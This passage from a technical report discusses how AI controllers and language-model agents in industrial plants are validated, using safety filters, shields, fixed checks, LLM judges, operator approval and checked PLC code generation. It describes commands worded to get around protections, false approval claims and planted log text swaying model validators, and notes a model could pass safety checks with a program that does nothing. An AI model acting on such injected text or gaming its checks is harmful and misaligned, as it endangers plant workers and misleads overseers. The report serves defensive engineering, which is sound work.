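q ≤ d + γ × m × 2 / 10

Suppose the level is 2.8 m, γ is 0.1, the outflow is 0.005 cubic metres a second and the valve acts at once. The margin is 0.2 m, so

q ≤ 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.009 cubic metres a second

If the AI commands 0.02, the filter replaces it with 0.009, the nearest permitted value. The level rises 2 cm in the next 10 seconds instead of 7.5 cm. A command of 0.006 passes through unchanged. The filter can always find a permitted command because the margin cannot shrink when the valve is shut.

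With several actuators, the "nearest" command is usually the one with the smallest sum of squared changes. If the tank had two inlets and the AI commanded 0.012 and 0.008, the filter would subtract 0.0055 from each and pass 0.0065 and 0.0025. In larger plants, a small optimisation program finds the nearest command in every cycle. Control engineers call a function such as m a control barrier function.

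The value of γ determines how early the filter intervenes. With γ = 0.1 and the same outflow, it starts to restrict full inflow at 2.25 m, below the normal setpoint of 2.5 m, so it slows ordinary refilling. With γ = 0.5, it does not restrict full inflow until 2.85 m.

Like any other validator, the filter needs its own computer and its own level reading.

### Slow valves and wrong models

The tank's real valve takes 30 seconds to close. Suppose an operator switches on the AI and its filter when the level is 2.95 m and the valve is fully open. The filter calculates a positive margin of 5 cm and orders a much lower inflow. But even if it ordered the valve to close completely, the level would peak at about 3.03 m.

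The remedy is to calculate the margin from the level at which the liquid would come to rest. With v for the valve opening, the earlier section on output checks found this to be level + 0.15v², so the new margin is

m = 3.0 − (level + 0.15v²)

At 2.95 m with the valve fully open, this margin is −0.10 m, so the filter can warn the operator that it is too late for a safe handover. As proved earlier, closing the valve never raises the resting level, so "close" satisfies the filter's condition whenever the margin starts at zero or more.

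A wrong model does more damage. Suppose somebody shuts the tank's outlet, but the filter still assumes an outflow of 0.005. To keep the sums simple, let the valve act at once again. The filter now allows too much inflow in every step, and with γ = 0.1 the true margin follows

next m = 0.9 × m − 0.025

Starting from 2.8 m, the level passes the limit within a minute. If the tank is tall enough, the level keeps rising until it settles at 3.25 m. The filter reports no error in its calculation during the rise.

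If the model understates the rise in level by up to e in each step, the margin can fall to −e/γ, which means the level can exceed the limit by e/γ. Here that is 0.025 / 0.1, or 25 cm. With γ = 0.5 it would be 5 cm. A small γ therefore makes the tank more sensitive to a lasting error in the model, even though it looks cautious because the filter brakes early. To allow for the error, an engineer can lower the limit by e/γ or use the worst plausible value in the model. With an assumed outflow of zero, the cap at 2.8 m falls from 0.009 to 0.004.

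A filter can also make a process behave badly while keeping it within its limits. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, note that adding a filter to a stable controller can produce endless oscillation, runaway motion or unwanted resting points. For example, a robot whose target lies straight behind an obstacle may stop in front of the obstacle and stay there forever, because "stop" is the permitted command nearest to "straight on". Tuning the controller and the filter together removed such resting points in the paper's simulated obstacle-avoidance problems, which had simple linear dynamics.

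### Shields and fallback controllers

When the choices are discrete, such as starting or stopping a pump, engineers can work out in advance which ones are permitted. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a set of allowed actions for each state, and requires the shield to change the controller's choice only when that choice is not in the set.

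Suppose the tank's inlet could only be shut, half open or fully open, and changed position at once. With no outflow, half open adds 5 cm in 10 seconds and fully open adds 10 cm. The shield is then a short table:

| Level | Allowed positions |
|---|---|
| Up to 2.90 m | Shut, half open, fully open |
| Above 2.90 m, up to 2.95 m | Shut, half open |
| Above 2.95 m | Shut |

An inspector can check three lines by hand, which makes a shield attractive for the small, sealed validators of the previous section. But the table grows quickly as measurements are added. If an engineer divides each measurement into 60 ranges, one measurement gives 60 states and five give 778 million. The learned controller at Darmstadt had a rule of this kind, a mask that kept it from switching off a heat and power unit before the unit had run for three hours.

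A shield, like a filter, depends on a model. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers strict guarantees for systems with a finite number of states if the designer knows the part of their behaviour that matters for safety. Estimates of that behaviour from data contain errors, and *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a shield built on single best estimates can violate the safety property it is meant to enforce. The paper proposes a more cautious model that allows for the uncertainty. A shield built on this model guarantees safety with high confidence rather than certainty.

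A filter or shield suits a policy that is mostly right but occasionally issues an unsafe command. If the policy has gone badly wrong, a fallback controller, as in the Simplex design, is more suitable, because a filter could leave the plant running for hours on the permitted commands closest to the policy's bad ones. The three methods work well together. Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig present an architecture, adapted from the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, in which one component restricts the AI's output, and a supervisor compares that output with a safe range and can switch to a backup that does not use AI.

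For a plant like the tank, a sensible rule would be to filter every command and hand over control if the filter has to make large corrections for, say, a minute. Waiting that long is safe only because the filter keeps the tank within its limit in the meantime.

### What does a filter cost?

*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a filter with the alternative of penalising violations in the reward. The test system is a simulated cart that balances a pole, like the pendulum in the S3A experiment:

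| Controller | Steps outside the limits | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, unguarded | 23.0% | 88.5 |
| Learned, with a penalty for violations | 21.8% | 54.4 |
| Learned, with a filter | 0% | 88.6 |

The penalty reduced the score by more than a third and prevented almost no violations, although its results varied widely over the three training runs. The filter prevented every violation without measurably lowering the score. Across all the tasks in the paper, the accuracy of the filter's model in forecasting the system's next state was the main predictor of whether the filter worked, which agrees with the calculation for the tank.

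A cart can balance a pole without going near its limits, so the filter had little effect on performance. The loss should be larger in a plant, where the most profitable operating point is often close to a limit. At Darmstadt, the engineers replaced continuous settings with a few fixed ones to keep the real network stable. Lademann and colleagues acknowledge that this limited what the AI could achieve, but they did not measure how much of the 3.6% extra cost was due to it. For the simulated paper machine and chemical plant, caution meant that the procedure abstained on 11.4% of policies, some of which may have been better than the conventional controller.

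### Does the controller come to lean on its filter?

If the tank's policy trains with the filter in place and earns more reward when the tank is fuller, training gives the policy no incentive to limit its requests. It can request full inflow all the time, because the filter trims each request and no overflow occurs in training. The level then creeps towards 3.0 m and stays there, with the filter in effect controlling it.

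*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same effect as an advantage. In its simulated grid worlds, the shield lets the learner focus on its task instead of learning to avoid danger by trial and error. A critic would reply that this leaves the learner unable to avoid danger when the shield fails.

The proof for the filter still holds because it covers any request at any time, but a learned controller changes how often the plant depends on the filter. The protection channel from the previous section has 10⁻⁶ unnoticed failures an hour and is tested once a year. If the level rises dangerously once in ten years, the tank overflows about once in 2,300 years. If the policy makes an excessive request every day, any failure of the same filter leads to an overflow within a day, so the tank overflows about once in 114 years, or 20 times as often.

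The higher level also leaves less time to react. With the outlet shut, full inflow raises the level from 2.98 m to the limit in two seconds, compared with 50 seconds from the normal setpoint.

Training provides part of the protection. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends training the controller on the executed command as well as the one it proposed. If the filter cuts 0.02 to 0.009 and the result is good, the credit should go to 0.009. Otherwise the policy learns to propose 0.02 at 2.8 m.

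*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) filters the commands during training and also rewards the policy for choosing safer ones, so that the policy learns to stay within the limits itself. A humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. Yang and colleagues also note that a policy trained without knowledge of its filter can be too cautious once the filter is added. The robot's success is a good argument for training this way, but not for removing the filter from a plant, because an independent check is not supposed to rely on the policy behaving well.

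Plants can also monitor how much the policy relies on its safety filter. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests filters on systems including four linked tanks, adds up the squared differences between the requested and executed commands. If a plant logs this sum and it rises from month to month, the policy is relying more on its filter or the process has drifted from the conditions the policy was trained on. Before installation, engineers can switch the filter off in the simulator and count the violations, which shows how the policy would behave if the filter failed.

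The simplest protection is a second, stricter limit for the AI. If ordinary rules on the PLC kept the learned controller below 2.7 m, the filter would make no corrections on a normal day, and any correction would be unusual enough to investigate. The tank would hold a little less liquid, much as Google accepted smaller savings when it narrowed its AI's operating range.

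## Can a language model's plant commands be validated, and can a language model validate them?

The learned controller at Yokkaichi moves two valves, and a safety filter can correct a valve position by changing one number. A language model is more likely to do part of an operator's job. If a pump fails, it might propose starting the standby pump and cutting the feed by a fifth, and explain why in plain English. A filter has no obvious way to find the nearest safe version of such a plan, so a validator usually has to accept or refuse it. The validator also has to take the fault into account, because a plan that works in normal operation may be useless or dangerous after a fault.

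### Propose, simulate, approve

Researchers have mostly studied this for fault-tolerant control, which means keeping a process running safely after something in it has broken. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, divide the work among six software components. They call all six "agents", although only two always use a language model:

| Component | What it does | What it relies on |
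|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Detects a fault by comparing measurements with normal operation | Statistics or a trained fault detector |
| Planning | Chooses the operating state the plant should move to | Language model |
| Action | Turns the plan into commands or setpoints | Language model |
| Simulation | Tries the commands on a model of the faulty plant | Fixed code |
| Validation | Compares the simulated result with interlocks, limits and a maximum recovery time | Mainly fixed code |
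| Reprompting | Sends the reasons for a refusal back to the planning or action component | Prewritten text, or a language model |

If the agents don't find an acceptable plan in time, the plant's safety system takes over. A language model writes the plan and may explain a refusal, but fixed code makes most of the approval decision. The two language-model components query a database of the plant's equipment, operating states and limits, which helps them choose valves that exist and commands that the plant accepts.

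*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to choose the validator. A symbolic validator uses a description of the plant to check whether the valve named in a plan exists and whether the plant can get from its present state to the proposed one. This takes almost no time, so the model can have many attempts. A simulation takes longer but also catches plans that are permitted but don't work, such as a temperature target that the plant cannot reach because the cooling valve is already fully open. Since each simulated attempt is slow, the refusal should include which limit the plan broke, by how much and with which actuator.

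The tutorial also lists cases where a language model is the wrong tool: when existing rules already cover the problem, when the plant must react within milliseconds, or when only a few faults are possible. Overflow protection for the tank meets only the first and third conditions, and a rule that closes the inlet at 2.81 m is better than any plan a model could write.

Providers of cloud models can change them without notice, so Vyas and colleagues advise plants that use a language model to record its version with every decision. They also recommend replaying a set of recorded faults after each update and accepting the new version only if its plans still pass the validator.

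### Results on two simulated plants

*From Detection to Action* tests the design on simulations of a small mixing unit and a chemical reactor. In the mixing unit, three tanks fill and then empty in turn into a fourth, through a main pump or a bypass pump. The agents switch pumps and valves on or off. In the reactor, ordinary controllers regulate temperature, level and inflow, and the agents may change only the setpoints. The team ran each fault ten times with each of two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, which are now well behind the strongest models.

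GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 50 of its mixing runs and GPT-4o-mini in 41 of 50. These runs covered a failed pump, a weakened pump, a blocked line, a leak and a faulty sensor. (The paper's overall figures, 60 of 60 and 51 of 60, include ten runs per model that it does not assign to a fault.) On the reactor, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. Six of GPT-4o-mini's seven reactor failures came from a cooling valve stuck nearly shut.

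A run counted as a success only if the model produced a plan that passed validation within a fixed number of attempts. A run in which the fallback rescued the reactor counted as a failure, so a failure does not mean the simulated plant had an accident.

The failures suggest that a validator has to catch unwanted activations. With the weakened pump, GPT-4o-mini always switched on every device it needed, but 71 of its 184 commands for that fault were unwanted activations of the main pump. A list of permitted devices for each operating state would block them, and Vyas and colleagues recommend building such a restriction into the action component. Feedback corrected 44% of the runs that needed correction with the weakened pump, but none with the stuck cooling valve.

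Runs averaged 33 to 41 seconds on the mixing unit and 43 to 52 seconds on the reactor. A single call to the language model took two to three seconds, and much of the rest went to looking up plant data, simulating the plan and trying again. The tank can fill from its setpoint to its limit within a 52-second run. The agents can help a plant recover, but a faster check has to keep the plant safe while they run.

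### What the simulation does not include

The simulation tests a plan against the fault that the monitoring component has reported. If the monitoring component misses a blockage in the tank's outlet, the simulation assumes too much outflow, as the safety filter did, and the validator can approve a plan that overfills the tank.

Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can simulate a truly new fault before describing it. Their tutorial recommends language models mainly for faults that engineers have not listed in advance, so simulation is least able to check the model in the cases where it would be most useful.

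*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, also favours testing commands on a simulation that runs in step with the plant. It describes the main open problem as combining existing safety mechanisms into one architecture with an end-to-end formal guarantee. The output check described earlier already provides a guarantee, but only against overflow. It would close the valve on the blocked tank in time, whatever the simulation had predicted, but it would not stop a bad plan from ruining a batch.

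### "Set machine speed to 100 RPM"

An operator can also instruct a language model directly. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) cites a spray-coating machine whose settings a model can change on request. The machine's architecture has no safety check between the model and the controller, although its designers note that one could be added.

Taukoor and colleagues show that a filter reading the operator's request cannot provide that check. Their example is a machine with a light curtain, a sensor that detects when something interrupts its beams. If the operator types "set machine speed to 100 RPM", the command is allowed when the curtain is clear and the other safety conditions hold, but forbidden when something, perhaps an arm, is interrupting the beam.

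The proof takes only a few lines. Let c be the text of the command and f any filter that receives nothing else. The text is the same in both situations, so f(c) is the same too. The correct answers differ, so the filter is wrong in one of the two situations. A filter that guesses does no better on average. If it allows the command with probability q, it is right with probability q when the curtain is clear and 1 − q when something interrupts it. The expected number of correct answers is

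q + (1 − q) = 1

out of two. A larger or better-trained model has the same limit. Giving the filter the plant's rules does not help either, because the rule "no movement while the beam is interrupted" is useless without a reading from the curtain. "Open the inlet" has the same problem, since it is harmless when the tank is at 1 m and dangerous when it is at 2.95 m.

#### Fifteen pairs

Taukoor and colleagues then tested what models do with and without the machine's state. They wrote 15 pairs of cases for a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. Both cases in a pair contain the same command, but the state of the machine makes it safe in one and unsafe in the other. In 12 pairs, only one value differs. Four openly available models, with 7 to 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set in training), had to allow or deny each command. A pair counted only if both answers were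 right:

| Model | Command only | Command and rules | Command, rules and machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

The three successes without machine state were luck, because the model received identical input for both cases and its answers varied between calls.

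Counting pairs prevents a misleading comparison. The full test had 50 cases, 33 unsafe and 17 safe. When the models received only the command, Mistral Small denied everything and got 33 right, while Mistral 7B allowed everything and got 17 right. Mistral Small's score is almost twice as high, but neither model could tell safe cases from unsafe ones. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same weakness even when it received the machine state, denying 94% of the cases.

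Mistral 7B probably did not get its four pairs right by chance, although random guessing would get 3.75 right on average. Whenever the model gave different answers to the two cases in a pair, both were correct, and when the researchers swapped the two states, it correctly reversed its answers to four pairs.

The researchers also tried two guardrail models, which screen text for harmful content. Llama-Guard 3 flagged none of the 28 commands whose safety depended on machine state. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but also flagged 26 of 49 commands that the researchers had labelled harmless.

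A simple program that applied the rules directly got all 15 pairs right. Taukoor and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because the same rules had defined the correct answers. The perfect score shows that the rules and the machine state were enough to decide each case, but the program would have scored 15 even if one of the rules had been wrong.

The test was also limited in size and realism. The researchers wrote most of it themselves, and only the filling station's rules came from a real PLC program. They did not run any of the commands on a real or simulated machine. The models received complete, current and clearly labelled readings, which a plant cannot always provide. Stronger models might get all 15 pairs right, so the scores are weak evidence about the best models available now. This limitation does not apply to the proof, which does not depend on which models the researchers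 chose.

Even a correct approval can be out of date by the time the machine starts. If a model takes two seconds to approve the 100 RPM command, somebody can reach through the light curtain in that time. Taukoor and colleagues therefore want the controller to keep its own interlocks, in addition to any check on the command.

### What makes a recommendation admissible?

Most tests of industrial language models ask whether the model identified the fault. Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, argue that this is the wrong thing to judge, because a correct diagnosis can lead to a harmful action. Their framework evaluates the proposed action against five conditions:

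- The record of the proposal is complete and refers to things that exist in the plant.
- The evidence is available, current and consistent with the state of the plant.
- The proposal addresses the relevant hazard, or passes the decision to somebody else.
- The model has the authority to propose the action, and the action follows the plant's procedures.
- The predicted physical consequences stay acceptable for a period that the model cannot shorten.

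A proposal that fails any condition is inadmissible and receives no score, so a persuasive explanation cannot make up for a missing reading. Only admissible proposals are compared for usefulness.

"Verify", "hold" and "escalate" count as proper answers when the evidence is poor or the model lacks authority. Suppose the tank's level sensor reads 2.0 m, but the plant has marked it as unreliable. A recommendation to open the inlet fails the evidence condition, even if the level is 2.0 m, but a recommendation to send somebody to check the level can pass.

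Misra and colleagues distinguish three degrees of authority. A model may give advice only, propose limited corrections for a person to approve, or propose actions within a fixed range for automatic execution. Worsening evidence can reduce the model's authority, but a request for more in the model's output can never increase it.

Fixed rules and plant models decide whether each of the five conditions is met, and a language model is not allowed to be the main judge. The same record always gets the same verdict, though the engineers who wrote the rules may have made mistakes. The first release covers a reactor and a distillation column. Misra and colleagues report no results for any language model, and they state that passing is neither a safety certificate nor permission to run a plant.

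### A second model as judge

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compares how a plant fares with fixed checks and with a language-model judge in the same position. The simulated plant makes acetone and has 11 protective interlocks that the agents cannot change. In each of 20 scenarios, one to three things go wrong. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of them.

The judge was a second call to the model that had written the plan. It received the current readings, the diagnosis and the command limits, so it did not lack machine state as the text-only filters did. It had to decide whether the plan addressed the fault, pushed the process in the right direction, stayed away from the protective limits and was proportionate. The fixed checks were the first four conditions of ADMITBench, and some runs added a simulation of the next 30 minutes. The table gives the results for GPT-5 nano, a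 small OpenAI model that could make a new decision every five minutes while the fault lasted:

| Check on the model's plans | Plant stops in 20 scenarios | Saving compared with no agent, at assumed prices |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the plant can carry out the command | 9 | $179,000 |
| Second call to the same model | 11 | $135,000 |
| Simulation | 5 | $260,000 |
| Fixed checks | 5 | $259,000 |
| Fixed checks and simulation | 6 | $237,000 |

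Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, produced similar results under a slightly different procedure. The plant stopped 13 times without validation, 15 times with the judge and 7 times with fixed checks.

Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once, so two extra stops may be due to chance, and the results do not establish that a judge makes matters worse. There was no sign that the judge helped either model, whereas fixed checks prevented nearly half of the stops with both. The plant was also paused while the agents and validators worked, and the simulation matched it exactly, which no simulation of a real plant does. Vyas and Mercangöz also co-wrote ADMITBench, so an independent replication would be valuable.

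A "stop" in this test usually means that an interlock shut the plant down as intended, so the test measures how well each validator preserves production. It is weaker evidence of whether a validator could replace the interlocks, and Vyas and Mercangöz state that none of the five arrangements certifies safety. Some stops were probably unavoidable with any validator, since in four scenarios with lost condenser cooling they found no single permitted action that would have saved the run.

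Shared errors are a plausible reason for the judge's poor results, and Vyas and Mercangöz raise the possibility. As an invented example, suppose a model writes a harmful plan for 4% of faults, and a judge with independent errors misses 10% of those plans. The plant then carries out a harmful plan for 0.4% of faults. Now suppose half of the harmful plans come from a misreading that the judge repeats. The judge misses all of those and 10% of the rest, or 55% of harmful plans, so the plant carries out a harmful plan for 2.2% of faults. This is the common-cause problem from the section on independence, with β at 50%. A judge model from another company might repeat fewer of the mistakes, but it would still read the same diagnosis and plant data.

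### What a model can read and a rule cannot

A language model has one advantage as a validator, which is that it can use written information that a numerical rule doesn't check. Suppose a technician is cleaning the tank, and the only record of this is a work permit. A rule that compares the level with 3.0 m would allow the inlet to open because the level is zero, but a model that reads the permit could reject the command.

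The tests by Taukoor and colleagues offer some support for using models in this way. Once Mistral Small had the plant's rules, it refused 85 of 87 commands worded to get around a protection, and it still allowed 31 of the 49 commands labelled harmless. A rule evaluator that reads only numbers would not detect such wording.

But anyone who can write text that the model reads can try to influence its verdict. Ten commands in the same test claimed to have been approved but gave no evidence. Mistral 7B refused none of them from the text alone and one when it had the rules. When the same model translated the ten commands into controller actions, an instruction to refuse unsafe requests did not stop any of them. Mistral Small refused nine of the ten when it had the rules, so a better model helps. Vyas and colleagues still regard hidden instructions in plant text as a credible threat to any agent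 that reads it.

In the technician example, an intruder could add a line to the shift log saying that the work is finished. That line could mislead both the model that proposed opening the inlet and a judge that reads the log. A rule evaluator wired to the level sensor does not use the log, so an intruder would have to falsify the sensor's signal instead. The fixed checks in *OperAItor* take a related precaution by accepting measurements and alarms from a trusted record as evidence, but not the model's own diagnosis.

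It would therefore be sensible to let a model object to a command but never approve one that the fixed rules refuse. Refusing a recovery plan can end in a shutdown, so objections suit decisions that can safely wait. If a hazard matters enough, engineers should turn the text into a signal that a rule can use. For example, a switch that the technician locks in the "person inside' position could cut the power to the inlet valve, so that the technician's life would not depend on a model reading the permit correctly.

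### A person who approves

Official guidance generally advises keeping a person in the loop, and many designs do. The dissertation *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) treats its agents as assistants whose outputs stay under the user's control. It leaves interface design and the division of responsibility between people and agents to future work.

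The time available to respond to a fault varies widely. In the 18 *OperAItor* scenarios that led to a shutdown when the faults persisted and nobody intervened, nine shutdowns came within 15 minutes of the first fault, five after 36 to 40 minutes and four after more than an hour. The fastest came just under seven minutes after a pump failed on the distillation column. In a separate test, the monitoring software took two minutes to confirm that fault. The agent and the operator would therefore share less than five minutes, probably with several alarms sounding.

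Five minutes may be enough for an operator to approve starting a standby pump, but it is very little time to review a plan that involves three simultaneous faults. If a tank is filling at full flow, there is no time for approval. The plant also needs a rule for when the operator does not answer. The cautious rule is not to execute the plan and to let the safety system act if necessary, as it would without the agent.

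The operator also depends on the display, which may be false, as it was during the Stuxnet attack. Even an accurate display can mislead if it mainly shows the model's own summary. Misra and colleagues warn that an explanation can sound credible when the action is unsafe, and that a confident wrong recommendation can lead people to trust the machine too much. The approval screen should therefore show readings from the validator's own sensors and the results of the fixed checks next to the proposal, so that the operator has more to judge than the model's writing.

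Operators may also start approving proposals out of habit. Suppose a model makes a proposal every 15 minutes, or 96 a day, which is about as often as the operators at Yokkaichi used to adjust their valves. If one in 1,000 is harmful, the operators see a harmful one about every ten days. An operator who approves everything without reading it is right 99.9% of the time and finishes faster than one who checks each proposal.

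These studies did not measure how strong this habit would be in a control room that uses such agents. Misra and colleagues list undue trust and alarm fatigue among the effects that ADMITBench captures only partly, and they call for studies with real operators. Such a study could use the pairs that Taukoor and colleagues used on models. In a training simulator, operators could receive the same proposal twice, some days apart, once when the plant's state makes it safe and once when it does not. Operators who approve it both times are not checking it against the plant's state.

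Fixed checks can make the operator's task more manageable by rejecting inadmissible plans before anyone reads them. Operator approval is then most useful for a few slow, unusual decisions, such as whether to keep a damaged plant running until the next shift. The fixed checks should still apply after the operator approves a command, because a tired or misinformed person can approve a dangerous one.

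## How are control programs written by language models checked?

Each command that a language model proposes needs a check. If the model writes the control program instead, engineers can check the program before the PLC runs it, but any mistake they miss will stay in the running program until someone notices it.

### From a written specification to a program

A control program often starts from a control narrative, a prose document of 5 to more than 500 pages that describes how the plant should behave. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which acid may flow into a reactor only while the level is above 20% and below 90%. To program this rule, a control engineer selects ready-made function blocks for the level sensor and the flow controller, and connects them so that a high or low level stops the flow. Programming one section of a narrative typically takes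 one to two hours, followed by extensive testing.

Narratives can be inexact, inconsistent or incomplete, so the engineer programming from them also has to work out what the writer meant. If a language model writes the program instead, it has to make these interpretations.

Changes to a program already in use are harder to check. The new code has to work with the old code, and it may start with values that the old program left behind, as in the earlier example of the "tripped" flag.

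### What commercial assistants could do in 2026

Siemens launched its Eigen Engineering Agent in April 2026, according to Motion and Mechatronics (2026). It connects to TIA Portal, the software in which engineers program Siemens controllers. Siemens' *Eigen Engineering Agent* lists the agent's tasks as writing new code, adapting existing code, generating tests and fixing compile errors. According to Siemens' *10 ways Industrial AI is changing how engineers work*, the agent can also build a whole project from a plain-language description of a machine. It checks and revises its own output before an engineer reviews it. Siemens claims "up to 80 percent higher solution quality" but does not explain how it measured quality. Antomatix's blog post *Siemens Eigen Engineering Agent* reports that Siemens also says it cannot guarantee correct code and that engineers must check the results.

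WAGO, a German maker of controllers, sells a more limited assistant based on an OpenAI model. According to the product manual (WAGO, 2026), the assistant is a chat window inside the programming software. It does not read the project's source code, so engineers paste in code and copy the answers out. WAGO advises customers to test all output before using it in a plant and prohibits using the software in high-risk areas where a failure could endanger life.

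None of these sources shows that an assistant can load a program into a controller without a person. The WAGO manual describes no such function. In Spec2Control, which ABB is building into its engineering tools, the engineer tests the finished program and deploys it. Siemens' announcement and feature list do not mention loading. Siemens reports that in one customer's project a generated block was "added to the PLC in the TIA Portal project", but this does not necessarily mean that the block reached a running controller.

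A plant is safer if it denies the agent's account permission to download and keeps the controller's write protection on. It should not rely on the feature being absent, because engineers also use TIA Portal to load programs.

### The generate-and-check loop

Researchers usually put the model in a loop with automatic checks:

1. The model drafts a program from the specification.
2. A compiler translates the draft or reports errors, such as a variable that the program never declares.
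3. A simulated PLC runs the program on test inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones.
4. A model checker searches for a sequence of inputs that violates a safety property.
5. After any failure, the software returns the error message, failed test or counterexample to the model, which writes a new draft.

The loop ends when a draft passes every check or the allowance of time and attempts runs out.

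If the model had written the faulty tank program described in the section on updates, the counterexample would show that the inlet opens in scan 101, which is far more useful than the message "unsafe".

The loop also needs a check that the program performs its intended task. A program that never opens the inlet satisfies every property that forbids overflow, so a model could pass the safety check by writing such a program.

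An incorrect property is more harmful in an automatic loop than in a manual review. At ITER, most of the first counterexamples came from an incomplete property, which the engineers corrected. An automatic loop would have sent those counterexamples back to the language model, which might have changed a correct program until it satisfied the incorrect property.

LLM4PLC (Fakih and colleagues, 2024), an early system of this kind, combined compiler feedback, formal verification and human feedback. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviews it alongside several successors. Agents4PLC divides planning, coding and repair among several language-model agents, AutoPLC looks up similar programs before it writes, and SemaPLC lets the model call the checking tools itself.

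### Spec2Control and its 98.6%

Spec2Control relies more on the engineer than on an automated loop. A language model selects the function blocks, connects them and fills in settings such as alarm levels. Another call to the model checks that the result is complete and well formed. Ordinary code then converts the result into a diagram, which the engineer reviews.

Koziolek and colleagues, who work at ABB, tested GPT-5 on 65 sections from ten control narratives. Because customers' documents are confidential, they generated the narratives with a language model and had experienced engineers check them. GPT-5 identified the right control strategy in all 65 sections and made 98.6% of the connections that those strategies required. It also set 168 of 173 alarm values correctly. At that rate, a plant with 1,000 alarm values would have about 29 wrong ones. The errors included values that did not appear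 in the narrative.

The 98.6% excludes what Koziolek and colleagues call "glue logic", which connects the main blocks, because there are many correct ways to write it. This is the part of the program that matters most for safety, and in the reactor example it includes the interlocks. The researchers report that the model turned the narratives' interlocks into correct expressions, but they give no count. They also found that the limited set of function blocks led the model to improvise or omit some safety features.

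The paper estimates that the tool saves 94–96% of an engineer's time, but this excludes checking whether the program does what the narrative requires. That check takes a median of about 43 minutes a section, compared with an estimated 86 to 128 minutes to build the section by hand. Adding the check to both methods reduces the saving to 63–72%, which is still large. Most of the remaining work is then review, which an engineer in a hurry can skimp on.

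### PLCWorld

Kim and colleagues judge a program by what happens to the equipment. In their benchmark, PLCWorld, the program runs scan by scan with a simulated plant. The program's outputs move grippers, lifts and conveyors, and the new positions determine the next sensor readings.

Suppose a gripper has to close on a part before a lift rises. The gripper takes between 0.10 and 0.20 seconds to close, and the control program waits 0.15 seconds before it starts the lift. The commands always come in the right order, but if the gripper takes longer than 0.15 seconds, the lift starts too early and leaves the part behind. The program should have waited for the sensor that confirms the grip.

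PLCWorld has 100 tasks, half about moving equipment and half about handling material. Easy tasks involve one function, medium tasks link several functions of one job, and hard tasks require separate jobs to share equipment or space. PLCWorld tests each program under several conditions, such as slower devices or different starting positions, for a total of 473 cases. It records separately whether the plant completed the task in time and whether it broke a safety rule, for example by moving where movement was prohibited.

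The researchers tested the benchmark before using it. Their reference programs completed all 473 cases safely, after small changes to the number types in 12 of them. They also wrote 542 deliberately faulty programs, and each triggered the rule it was meant to break in at least one condition.

Six models then wrote three programs for each task, without tools or feedback. The table pools the published counts:

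| Model | Cases with a program that could run | Task completed, all cases | Task completed, hard cases | Safety rule broken, of cases that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 63% | 25% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82% | 61% | 14% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 53% | 19% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92% | 49% | 3% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 65% | 38% | 1% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 2% | 0% | 26% |

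GPT-5.5 completed 84% of the easy cases and 84% of the medium ones, but had more trouble with the hard ones, where separate jobs had to share equipment. On the hard movement tasks, 65% of its runs broke a safety rule. Sharing may not be the only cause, because the hard tasks also have many more inputs and outputs. Kim and colleagues also tried doubling the final deadline, but no model's overall completion rate rose by more than 1.4 percentage points.

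#### Did the checking loops help?

Kim and colleagues also adapted four generate-and-check systems to the benchmark, all using GPT-5.5, and compared them with one round of GPT-5.5 working alone:

| System | Its own checks | Task completed, all cases | Task completed, hard cases | Safety rule broken, of cases that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | None | 61% | 27% | 19% |
| AutoPLC | Compiler | 63% | 26% | 16% |
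| LLM4PLC | Compiler, model checker | 58% | 17% | 19% |
| SemaPLC | Compiler, test runs | 55% | 11% | 19% |
| Agents4PLC | Compiler, model checker | 53% | 12% | 18% |

None of the systems was clearly better than GPT-5.5 alone, and the choice of tasks could explain the differences in overall completion. Kim and colleagues also tested adapted versions, removing LLM4PLC's human feedback and rebuilding Agents4PLC from its paper, so the originals might do better.

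Successful compilation was weak evidence of safety. The compiler accepted 94 of AutoPLC's 100 final programs. Those programs broke a safety rule in 62 (14%) of the 452 cases that tested them, and in 179 cases (40%) they broke a rule, failed the task or both. A compile error does not prove that a program's logic is wrong either. Another compiler rejected 31 of the 100 reference programs because of how they converted or mixed number types.

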